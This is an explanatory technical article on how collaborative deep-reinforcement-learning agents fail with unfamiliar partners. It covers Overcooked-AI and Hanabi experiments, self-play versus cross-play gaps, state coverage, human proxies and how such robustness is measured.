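# Robustness of collaborative agents trained with deep reinforcement learning: how they fail, how it is measured, and how it is improved

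## Teams of trained agents and what robustness means

A collaborative agent is a computer program that works towards a goal with another program or a person. Many researchers build such agents with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network chooses the agent's actions in a simulated task, the simulation returns a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely. When the team shares one score, the agents learn to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. Hoped-for uses include household robots that help many different people and self-driving cars from several manufacturers that must coordinate on the same road.

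Teams of this kind can score very highly in training, but the score only measures their performance under training conditions. Outside training, a partner may pause to think or follow another routine, a sensor may give noisy readings, or somebody may move the furniture. Robustness is how well a team keeps performing under such changes. Much of the research on it uses a simulated kitchen, and knowing its rules makes the general theory easier to follow.

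### The cooking game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players control chefs on a small grid with counters, pots, a serving area and unlimited dispensers of onions and dishes. The chefs put three onions in a pot, where they cook for 20 timesteps. One chef then takes the soup out with a dish and carries it to the serving area, and both players receive 20 points. At every timestep, each player picks one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, staying still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the chef. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 timesteps only by soups delivered, but early in training they also gave small rewards for useful steps such as placing an onion in a pot.

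The original game has five kitchen floor plans, called layouts. In Cramped Room, both chefs share a small space where they easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one chef is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, so the pair does best when they divide the work this way. In Coordination Ring, the chefs must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. Collisions are not a problem in Forced Coordination, but neither chef can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter works better than carrying them all the way round, but this strategy is less obvious.

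These five kitchens are still the standard benchmark. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report over 700 Overcooked papers on working with unfamiliar partners, and they test their own agents on the same five layouts. The software has since expanded slightly. The package on PyPI's *Overcooked-AI* page allows up to three ingredients per soup, and users can write or generate new layouts.

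Both chefs always see the whole kitchen. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game that is another benchmark, players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from a partner who can. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests cooperating teams in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and its successor, SMACv2, has more randomness and hidden information.

### The decision process

Zhang and colleagues define a two-player cooperative game by six components. In the kitchen they are easy to recognise:

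- the set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where one state records the chefs' positions, what they hold and what lies in the pots and on the counters;
- the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
- the transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- the shared reward $R$;
- the distribution $\rho_0$ of starting states;
- the horizon $H$, the length of the game.

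A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action; here the rule is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. For an agent with policy $\pi_c$ and a partner with policy $\pi_p$, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average total reward over many games:

$$J(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^c_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at timestep $t$, and $a^c_t$ and $a^p_t$ are the two players' actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a soup delivered 100 timesteps from now is worth a little over a third of one delivered now. Zhang and colleagues leave the discount out, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma=1$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) keeps it and lets a policy depend on the history of play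 as well as the current state. The history can provide information about the partner that a single view of the kitchen does not, such as whether the player controlling a motionless chef has stopped for a moment or left the keyboard.

Now suppose that the partner's policy stays fixed. The agent picks an action, the partner's policy produces another, and the transition function turns the two into a next state. From the agent's side, the last two steps merge into one. If the partner reacts only to the current state, the merged rule is

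$$\mathcal{T}'(s'\mid s,a^c)=\sum_{a^p}\pi_p(a^p\mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a^c,a^p)$$

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so this is now an ordinary problem for a single learner. The partner is, as Knott and colleagues put it, "part of the environment", like a door that opens on a schedule. More generally, they treat the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state, which the agent can only infer from what the partner does.

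Reinforcement learning on this problem searches for a best response, the policy that earns the most with that partner:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p)=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\pi_p)$$

In practice, training finds an approximation to it. Most of the kitchen experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm clips the training objective to remove the incentive for very large policy changes in one update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

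Even a perfect best response to one partner is not guaranteed to work with any other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the best response to a partner that always walks clockwise is to walk clockwise too. If the same agent is paired with a partner that walks the other way, the two chefs meet head-on, although each has a sensible routine. In the formula, a new $\pi_p$ means a new $\mathcal{T}'$, so the agent is in an environment where it has never trained. Situations that never arise with the training partner also contribute nothing to the expected return, so two policies can tie for the best expected return even if one of them behaves absurdly in those situations.

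### Where the partner comes from

The simplest partner for an agent is a copy of itself. In self-play, an agent trains on the shared reward with such copies or with teammates that learn alongside it. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) write the objective as a joint search over both halves of the team, $\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. If training converges, each half is a best response to the other.

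Several pairs of policies often share the top score, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everybody does the same. Such a choice is called a convention, and the self-play objective does not favour one convention over an equally good one. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may therefore produce agents that do well with their own teammates but cannot work with agents from the other run.

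Cross-play tests whether agents can cooperate with partners they did not train with. The experimenter trains several agents separately, pairs each with every other, and compares the average score with the self-play scores. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *OvercookedV2* with ten PPO agents per layout, over 500 episodes. In Cramped Room, the average score was nearly the same in self-play (259) and cross-play (257). In Counter Circuit, it fell from 163 to 59, or from about eight soups to three at 20 points a soup. Gessler and colleagues regard cross-play as an easy substitute for tests with unknown partners, because agents that cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to do better with anyone else. However, a high cross-play score does not show how well agents would work with a person, since agents trained by the same method have a lot in common.

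Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first. Hu and colleagues used the term for a fairly specific setting in which independent designers may agree beforehand on a learning rule but not on the strategies it produces, and their agents then meet and play once. Each agent may assume that the other's designer had the same problem in mind. This differs from ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research in which an agent typically learns about its new teammates while playing with them. Later usage is looser, and Zhang and colleagues apply the term to any unseen partner, including people.

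Agents need a great many games to learn, so researchers often train them with a model of human play instead of with people. The usual method is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning on recorded human play. The network receives a description of the state and learns to give a high probability to the action the human took. Carroll and colleagues kept between 12 and 17 recorded games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long, and divided them into two groups. They used one group to make a clone for training and the other to make a second clone, the human proxy, which stood in for people in the tests. The separation matters because an agent trained and tested with the same clone could score well by fitting that clone's quirks.

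Carroll and colleagues applied the fixed-partner reduction by embedding a clone in the environment and training an agent with PPO. The resulting agent approximates a best response to the clone, so it suits real people only as far as the clone resembles them, and that varies. When paired with themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average human on three of the layouts and clearly worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Some also got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forces a random action after three timesteps in the same position.

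### What can depart from training

An unfamiliar partner is one of several possible causes of failure, and different causes need different tests. Knott and colleagues separate unusual partners from unusual states by asking whether the right response depends on who the partner is. If a finished soup is sitting on a counter, somebody should deliver it, whatever the other chef is like. But if the other chef insists on delivering the soup it is holding, the agent should get out of its way. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines three other sources of failure, which are observations, actions and the environment, in 82,620 experiments covering robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids.

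| What departs | Where it enters the decision process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's policy | $\pi_p$ | The other chef stands still |
| The state reached | $s_t$ | Dishes clutter the counters |
| The observations | The agent's information about $s_t$ | A drone's sensors give noisy readings |
| The actions carried out | $a_t$ | A faulty motor makes a random movement |
| The environment | $\mathcal{T}$ or other fixed features of the task | Obstacles are larger and more numerous |

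The categories in the table's rows overlap. An unfamiliar partner soon leads the team into unfamiliar states, so a failure with a new partner may be a failure to cope with those states. Li and colleagues model a faulty actor as a mixture $\epsilon\hat{\pi}+(1-\epsilon)\pi$, in which the disturbing policy $\hat{\pi}$ takes over with probability $\epsilon$. To a teammate, that mixture is another partner policy. The line between state and environment also depends on how the model is written. Zhang and colleagues treat a new kitchen as a new distribution of starting states with the same transition function, though most people would call it a new environment. The table sorts disturbances by where they begin, but an experimenter who wants to know why a team failed still has to vary one row while holding the others fixed.

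### Robustness and resilience

A disturbance may last or it may pass, and Li and colleagues define a separate measure for each case. Let $\pi$ be the joint policy of the whole team and $u$ a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$. Write $G_k=\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^t r_t$ for the discounted reward that the team collects from timestep $k$ onwards, with $r_t$ the reward at timestep $t$. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance acts:

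$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U},\;s_0\sim\rho_0}\big[G_0 \;\big|\; u\text{ acts throughout}\big]$$

The team starts from a normal state, plays on under the disturbance, and collects whatever rewards $r_t$ it can. For resilience the clock starts later. The disturbance has pushed the team into some state $s_u$ by timestep $t_u$ and then stops. Resilience is the expected return from there on, in undisturbed play:

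$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U},\;s_u\sim\rho_u}\big[G_{t_u} \;\big|\; \text{play resumes from }s_u\text{ without }u\big]$$

where $\rho_u$ is the distribution of states that the disturbance leaves behind. Li and colleagues compare the two with a power grid in an earthquake. Robustness corresponds to how much of the supply survives the shock, resilience to how well the grid returns to normal service afterwards.

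A team can be robust without being resilient, or the reverse, as two of Li and colleagues' simulated drone tasks show. In one, where two drones each fly to their own goal, the team is resilient but not robust. With misleading noise in their observations, the drones reach roughly the right area but then drift. Once the noise stops, they fly to their goals without trouble from wherever it left them. In the other task, where two drones share a goal among obstacles, the team is robust but not resilient. With more and larger obstacles, the drones still arrive after some minor collisions. But when they restart without the disturbance from where it left them, one accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and both then struggle to settle. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the drones starting close to the goal, whereas in the other tests they start farther away.

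Both measures are raw returns, so a value says little about robustness unless it is compared with the same team's undisturbed score. A strong team that loses half its reward may still outscore a weak team that loses none. Both measures are also averages over $\mathcal{U}$, so many mild disturbances can hide a rare disastrous one.

The robustness formula can be extended to unfamiliar partners. Let $u$ be a partner's policy $\pi_p$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{P}$, and let $\pi_c$ be the policy of the agent under test. The formula then becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}[J(\pi_c,\pi_p)]$, the average return over partners. Choosing $\mathcal{P}$ is hard. Knott and colleagues point out that the true distribution is never available in advance, because people change their behaviour once the agent is among them.

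## Why a team that plays well together fails with a different partner

A team can fail with a new partner for several reasons. The two agents may follow incompatible conventions. The partner may lead the agent into a situation that never came up in its training. Or the agent may have learned to play with a skilled, predictable teammate and then meet one who is slow and makes mistakes. Gessler and colleagues add that a training run may settle on a mediocre strategy, which lowers the score with any partner and so is not really a coordination problem.

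In a full game of Overcooked these causes are hard to tell apart, and some of the clearest evidence comes from much smaller games.

### Incompatible conventions

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and the tenth gives 0.9. Both players know the rewards, but the levers have no agreed labels or order, so they cannot coordinate by both taking the first one.

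An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, because the pair can then earn the maximum every time. Which lever it settles on depends on the random seed. The probability that two agents from separate training runs have settled on the same lever is 1/9.

| Lever the agents learn to pull | Expected self-play score | Expected cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
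| One of the nine that pay 1.0 | 1.0 | 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Mixing the two choices does not help. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the expected cross-play score is

$$0.9\,q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

If each player pulls the lever with the lower payoff with probability $q$, their expected payoff is 0.11 at $q=0$, dips just below 0.10 when $q$ is about 0.11, and then climbs to 0.9 at $q=1$. Two strangers should therefore always pull that lever, the one lever that self-play rules out. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds. The self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed when paired with each other. Agents trained by other-play, which pairs an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, scored 0.9 both in training and with each other.

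The reason is symmetry, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains. The levers that give a reward of 1.0 are interchangeable, so a randomly relabelled policy picks each of them equally often. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both players can identify it from the description of the game alone.

The cross-play score of 0.11 is an average over pairs of self-play agents, which either match every time and score 1.0 or never match and score 0. A large spread between pairs is therefore one sign of clashing conventions, although it can have other causes.

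Agents trained to play Hanabi also fail with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners but only 2.52 with each other. Their hints had acquired meanings that only training partners shared. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

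Agents that play well with each other may still be hard for people to understand. Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play with an existing self-play agent. This agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed, which is a good cross-play result. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had lost all its lives. Unfamiliar situations may also have contributed to the low score, since people make moves that a trained agent would not.

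Conventions can also clash in tasks that, unlike Hanabi, hide nothing from the players. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put four agents in the centre of a five-by-five grid with four goals. Each agent has to reach a different goal, so there are 24 possible assignments. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own teammates and 77 with agents from other runs, which Kang and colleagues attribute to incompatible assignments. Incompatible assignments may not fully explain the drop. Kang and colleagues describe the reward as proportional to the number of agents that reach different goals, and four agents that each walked to a random goal would still cover two or three goals on average. A fall of more than 90% suggests that some agents also stopped working properly when their teammates were in unexpected places.

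### A partner who makes mistakes

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, even though people play differently from the programs' training opponents. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this works because Go is competitive. Suppose that self-play has converged on a pair of best responses, and let $J$ be the first player's expected return. In a zero-sum game, the training opponent was already doing as much damage as it could, so a different opponent $\pi'$ cannot make things worse. When the players share a score, the training partner was already helping as much as it could, so a different partner cannot make things better:

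$$\text{zero-sum:}\;\; J(\pi^1,\pi')\ge J(\pi^1,\pi^2)\qquad\qquad\text{shared score:}\;\; J(\pi^1,\pi')\le J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$$

The self-play score is thus a guaranteed minimum against opponents but only a maximum with partners. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree. The agent moves first and takes a branch that gives both players 8 if the partner then chooses well. But the partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

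Suppose one soup in the kitchen is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given the layout, the fastest plan is for the human player to fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the human is next to the dishes and clearly about to pick one up. An agent that has only learned to play with an optimal partner also goes for a dish, so nobody fetches the onion.

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI to find out how much such failures matter. They compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play and the second by population-based training, in which three agents trained with each other and a copy of the best, with slightly altered training settings, periodically replaced the worst. Neither used human data. The third trained with a behavioural clone of human players. They tested each kind with the human proxy, a second clone, and averaged the results over 100 games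 and five seeds. They also trained an agent directly with the proxy to estimate how well a learned agent can do with that partner.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored extremely well when paired with themselves. With the proxy, their scores dropped so far that they struggled to match a clone playing in their place. The proxy's mistakes explain part of the drop, since no agent could reach the self-play scores with such a partner. But most of the drop was avoidable, because the agent trained directly with the proxy scored much higher with it. The agent trained with the other clone came closer to that score than the self-play and population-trained agents did.

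Carroll and colleagues noticed some typical failures when they watched the games. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, whereas people use both, so an agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-trained agents usually handled traffic in only one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the person's chosen route when carrying onions.

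Carroll and colleagues then ran a study with 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with only one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest on three layouts, and on the other two it scored about as high as the better of the self-play and population-based training agents. Across all layouts, the kind of agent had a significant effect on the score ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<0.01$), and the clone-trained agent was significantly better than both self-play ($p=0.01$) and population-based training ($p<0.01$).

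The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt and the proxy does not. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a soup to the serving area by the same route, even when somebody was standing in the way. A person soon learns to step aside, while the proxy keeps blocking the route. Adapting in this way mostly helps the self-play and population-trained agents, because the clone-trained agent requires less adjustment from its partner. The clone was also a poor model of people on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts where the clone-trained agent had no clear lead. Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the study with people and repeated only the simulations, so the people and the proxy did not play with exactly the same agents.

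The main analysis also excluded 41 games. Some were broken recordings, but in many others the person ignored the cooking and mainly got in the agent's way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance ($p=0.06$). Removing them makes sense for measuring how well an agent works with someone who is trying to make soup. It is less clearly justified for measuring robustness, because a robust agent should also handle a partner who obstructs it.

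### States never met in training

Carroll and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. This variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to people, may be what helped.

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that unfamiliar states explained the failure, for two reasons. First, population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet its agents failed in much the same way. Second, a planning program failed too, although it recomputes a near-optimal plan for both players after every move and can do this from any state. Neither argument seems decisive. The population had only three agents with the same network design, and the procedure kept replacing agents with copies of the best one, so they may not have behaved very differently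 from each other. The planner failed largely because it assumed that its partner would move optimally, when human play is much slower. This shows that a wrong assumption about the partner is enough to cause failure, but a neural network may also have trouble with unfamiliar states. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

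Gessler and colleagues took up the question six years later. Their Button Game shows how unfamiliar states can imitate a clash of conventions. One agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. Alice presses one of $N$ buttons, which lights one of $2N$ bulbs, and Bob sees only the bulb. If Alice presses button $a$, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a+b,\qquad b=0\text{ for a cat and }1\text{ for a dog}$$

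An even number always means a cat, and an odd number a dog. The team gets 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a button, because the answer reaches Bob whichever one Alice presses. But if Alice settles on button 3 during self-play, Bob sees almost only bulbs 6 and 7 and learns to respond only to those. When he is later paired with an Alice who presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and his guess is more or less arbitrary. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, and the pairs succeeded with their own partners but failed with new ones. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and this Bob scored perfectly with every partner. The self-play Bobs failed because they had seen too few of the bulbs in training, though someone who looked only at the cross-play scores might well have concluded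 that the agents had incompatible codes.

To see how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind, Gessler and colleagues changed the states from which self-play games start. Knott, Carroll and colleagues had already tried starting from states in recorded human games, but here the states come from the agents themselves:

1. Take ten agents and let every pair play some games together.
2. Store every tenth state from these games.
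3. Train each agent by self-play as usual, but begin each game in a randomly chosen stored state.
4. Repeat this ten times in the course of training, with a fresh set of states each time.

An agent trained like this has to play on from the awkward positions that arise with unfamiliar partners. However, it never trains with another agent, so two agents cannot develop a convention by practising together. The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each of the two ways for every layout, with these average scores over 500 games:

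| Layout | Self-play (standard) | Cross-play (standard) | Gap | Self-play (varied starts) | Cross-play (varied starts) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

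Gessler and colleagues conclude from this that the gap between self-play and cross-play is "largely attributable to poor state coverage". The gap shrinks by 87% in Forced Coordination, which fits the claim very well. It shrinks by 58% in Counter Circuit and by only 40% in Coordination Ring, where most of the gap therefore remains on this measure.

The gap between self-play and cross-play slightly understates the improvement, though, because varied starts also raised the self-play scores. In Coordination Ring, for example, some agents found more efficient strategies worth around 300 points, which raised the self-play average. With standard training, cross-play scored 118 points below self-play in Coordination Ring and 104 below in Counter Circuit. Varied starts raised the cross-play scores by 102 and 81 points respectively. With standard training, some pairs in these layouts delivered almost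 no soup, while others did as well as in self-play. With varied starts, every pair delivered a reasonable number of soups.

The claim is right for Forced Coordination and plausible for the other two, but much remains unexplained. Clashing conventions could account for some of it. Some could come from pairing an agent that found a 300-point strategy with one that did not, which counts as bad training. Ten rounds of stored states may also have missed some situations.

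Varied starts may also fix clashes of convention. In a kitchen where both chefs see everything, a convention soon becomes visible in the chefs' positions. Some of the stored states from Coordination Ring presumably show two chefs blocking each other after choosing opposite directions. An agent that often starts in such a position learns how to get out of it, so its score with other agents improves even though a difference in convention caused the problem. The final tests also used the same ten agents whose games had supplied the starting states, so the result helps to diagnose the failures but is weaker evidence about partners from outside the group.

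The size of the original gap is not very stable either. Kang and colleagues also trained ten self-play agents per layout. Their self-play scores in Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit were close to those of Gessler and colleagues, but their cross-play scores were much lower:

| Layout | Cross-play, Gessler and colleagues | Cross-play, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 187 |
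| Coordination Ring | 96 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 32 |

In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues' agents kept more than two thirds of their score with unfamiliar partners, while Kang and colleagues' agents kept a twentieth. The two groups used different implementations and different amounts of training. Nobody knows whether varied starts would close the larger gap that Kang and colleagues found as well as they closed the smaller one.

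Training in many environments does not always prevent agents from forming conventions. Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents trained across many generated kitchens still behaved differently from one another in the same situation in Counter Circuit. When a chef stood below the right-hand pot with an onion, facing left, some agents tended to keep walking left and others to turn to the pot. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether this difference led to fewer soups. There is clearer evidence from a simpler foraging task, in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores fell when they had a new partner.

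Cross-play can also miss problems with unfamiliar states. In Cramped Room the gap was only 2 points, yet when Gessler and colleagues tried Carroll and colleagues' published agents in that kitchen, putting plates on several counters was enough to stop the agents making progress. They stood in corners or repeatedly put an onion down and picked it up again. Agents trained by the same method seldom fill a counter with plates when they play together, but people may do so within a minute. Gessler and colleagues accept that the original kitchens can still be a hard test with more varied partners. They object to using these kitchens to test zero-shot coordination between agents trained by the same method, where they think better state coverage is mostly enough.

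### When one chef knows something the other does not

Gessler and colleagues changed the rules of the game to make it a harder test of coordination. Each chef sees only two cells in each direction and starts in a random position. There are two possible recipes, each made from three units of one ingredient, and the game draws a new recipe after every delivery. Only one of the chefs can see the indicator that shows the current recipe. The correct soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. Because of this penalty, the uninformed chef earns nothing on average if it ignores its partner and alternates between the two soups. Gessler and colleagues also gave the agents a memory, since a chef has to remember the recipe after walking away from the indicator.

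They designed three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a larger version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed chef can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, but this costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but the game signals when a delivery was correct. Two strangers could use this feedback to work out what each other's signals mean.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed chef can still put the right ingredient in the pot and leave its partner to draw the conclusion.

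Agents that train together find solutions with smaller penalties. For example, they may agree that an ingredient on the middle counter stands for a particular recipe, instead of pressing the button, which carries a penalty. A partner from another training run attaches either no meaning or the opposite meaning to that signal. When paired with such partners, some agents stopped moving altogether, while others kept delivering the wrong soup.

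Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods: ordinary self-play, self-play with varied starts, other-play, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of them. They again used ten seeds and 500 games. The first column of scores gives the self-play agents' results with their own partners, and the rest are cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play agents with their own partners | Cross-play: self-play | Cross-play: varied starts | Cross-play: other-play | Cross-play: fictitious co-play |
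|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

A negative score means the team delivered more wrong soups than right ones. Scores vary widely between pairs, with standard deviations of up to 124 points, so the smaller differences between methods are unreliable. Fictitious co-play is the only method with a positive average in every layout, but its agents scored only 22 to 95 points with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues used populations of only eight agents and think larger ones might help.

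Varied starts made little difference in most of these layouts, but the cross-play score tripled in the simple version of Demo Cook. This may be because the layout has something in common with the Button Game. The ingredient in the pot identifies the recipe no matter who put it there, so an agent that can handle more situations can use it without a prior agreement. Researchers still use this layout to test whether agents can infer a recipe from what their partner carries and cooks, as in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

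In the Test-Time Protocol layouts, even training on every possible state would not fully prepare an agent for a new partner. One partner may leave an onion on the counter to mean one recipe, and the next may leave it in the same place to mean the other. The agent can find out which meaning applies only by trying a delivery and remembering whether it was correct.

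## Measuring performance with partners the agent has never met

Test results with unfamiliar partners depend heavily on who the partners are. Researchers use agents from other training runs, agents built specially for testing, models of people, and real people.

### The cross-play matrix

The results of a cross-play experiment fit into a square table, with one row and one column per agent. Each cell holds the average score of one pair, and the diagonal holds the self-play scores. In a kitchen where the two chefs have different jobs, each pair needs two cells, because agent A may do better as the left chef than as the right chef.

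Here is an invented matrix for four agents in a kitchen where the sides don't matter:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 200 | 180 | 190 | 170 |
| **B** | 180 | 210 | 0 | 190 |
| **C** | 190 | 0 | 200 | 180 |
| **D** | 170 | 190 | 180 | 190 |

The self-play scores average 200 and the six mixed pairs average 152, a drop that looks moderate even though B and C never deliver a soup together. Another four agents could have the same average with every pair scoring about 152, and they would be a much safer choice. The standard deviation across pairs distinguishes the two groups, since it is 68 in the first and close to 0 in the second. With more agents, a single failed pair affects the mean even less. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if 44 pairs score 180 and one scores 0, the mean is still 176.

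This is why the worst score and the spread should be reported with the mean. But the worst score tends to fall as the experimenter adds partners, and with only a few games per pair it may just be bad luck, so it means little without the number of partners and games. Reporting the full matrix is even better because it helps explain low scores. B and C both do well with A and D, so neither is simply a bad agent. If an agent's whole row were low, including its score with itself, poor training would be a more likely explanation.

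Agents trained by the same method can score much higher in cross-play with each other than with outside agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured both in Hanabi. They collected publicly available agents, some with handwritten rules and some trained by reinforcement learning, and had every pair play 125 games. The agent with the highest self-play score was trained with off-belief learning, which is designed to keep agents from relying on conventions. It scored 24.2 out of 25 with itself and 23.9 with agents from other runs of the same method, but only 13.5 with the whole pool. An other-play agent scored slightly lower on the first two measures (23.9 and 23.0) but almost three points higher on the third (16.4).

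The third measure depends on which agents are in the pool. This pool had no agents that imitate people, because their developers had not released them. Kang and colleagues report a similar test for Overcooked, called "held-out cross-play", with partners trained by different methods.

### Partners kept out of training

A held-out partner is any policy that the agent did not train with, but it may still behave like the policies used in training. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared populations of Overcooked agents that differed in their random seeds, training settings and network designs, and found that the populations had learned similar behaviour. An agent trained with one of these populations will find the others much like its training partners, so a good score with them is little evidence that it can work with unfamiliar partners.

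Random partners are unfamiliar and take no effort to build, but they have no skill, so the agent has little to coordinate with. Scripted partners can be both unfamiliar and competent. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, used scripts such as a chef that only puts onions in pots and one that leaves dishes all over the kitchen. However, someone has to write the scripts by hand for each task, and the tests cover only the habits the writer thought of.

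### Human proxies

A human proxy can play thousands of games overnight and behaves the same way in every experiment that uses it. Its weakness is the data it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained their evaluation proxies on five recorded games per layout, except for Forced Coordination, where they used only three games, or about 3,600 timesteps, to represent human players in general. Knott and colleagues had more data for their four new layouts, with 28 to 31 games each after they removed games in which the players performed poorly or did not seem engaged. This filtering makes sense for imitating competent players, but it also removes the distracted players who would be a good test of robustness.

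The recordings also contain little activity. Mahlau and colleagues found that 58% of the actions in the standard human dataset are "do nothing", and that clones trained on it mostly stand still. They suspect that the game ran too fast for the players to react, which seems plausible. In the trials that Wang and colleagues later ran with people, 400 timesteps took about a minute, or 0.15 seconds per decision. If the original recordings ran at a similar speed, many of the pauses are due to the game's speed and are poor evidence of how people cook.

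Because people pause so often, a model can predict their actions quite accurately and still be useless as a partner. A model that always predicted "do nothing" would be right 58% of the time but never deliver a soup. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a milder case, in which a model seemed to rival behavioural cloning largely because it kept predicting that the person would stay put. Measuring accuracy separately on the other actions is an easy way to catch this.

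Researchers have dealt with the idle clones in different ways. Carroll and colleagues relied only on their rule of forced random actions. Mahlau and colleagues and the developers of PECAN, another Overcooked training method, kept that rule and also removed "do nothing" from the clone's choices. A clone without that option plays differently from one that mostly stands still, so two papers can both report scores "with the human proxy" that are not comparable. The game has also changed. In newer versions, a chef can start cooking before all the ingredients are in the pot, which produces a worthless soup, and Mahlau and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which version other researchers used.

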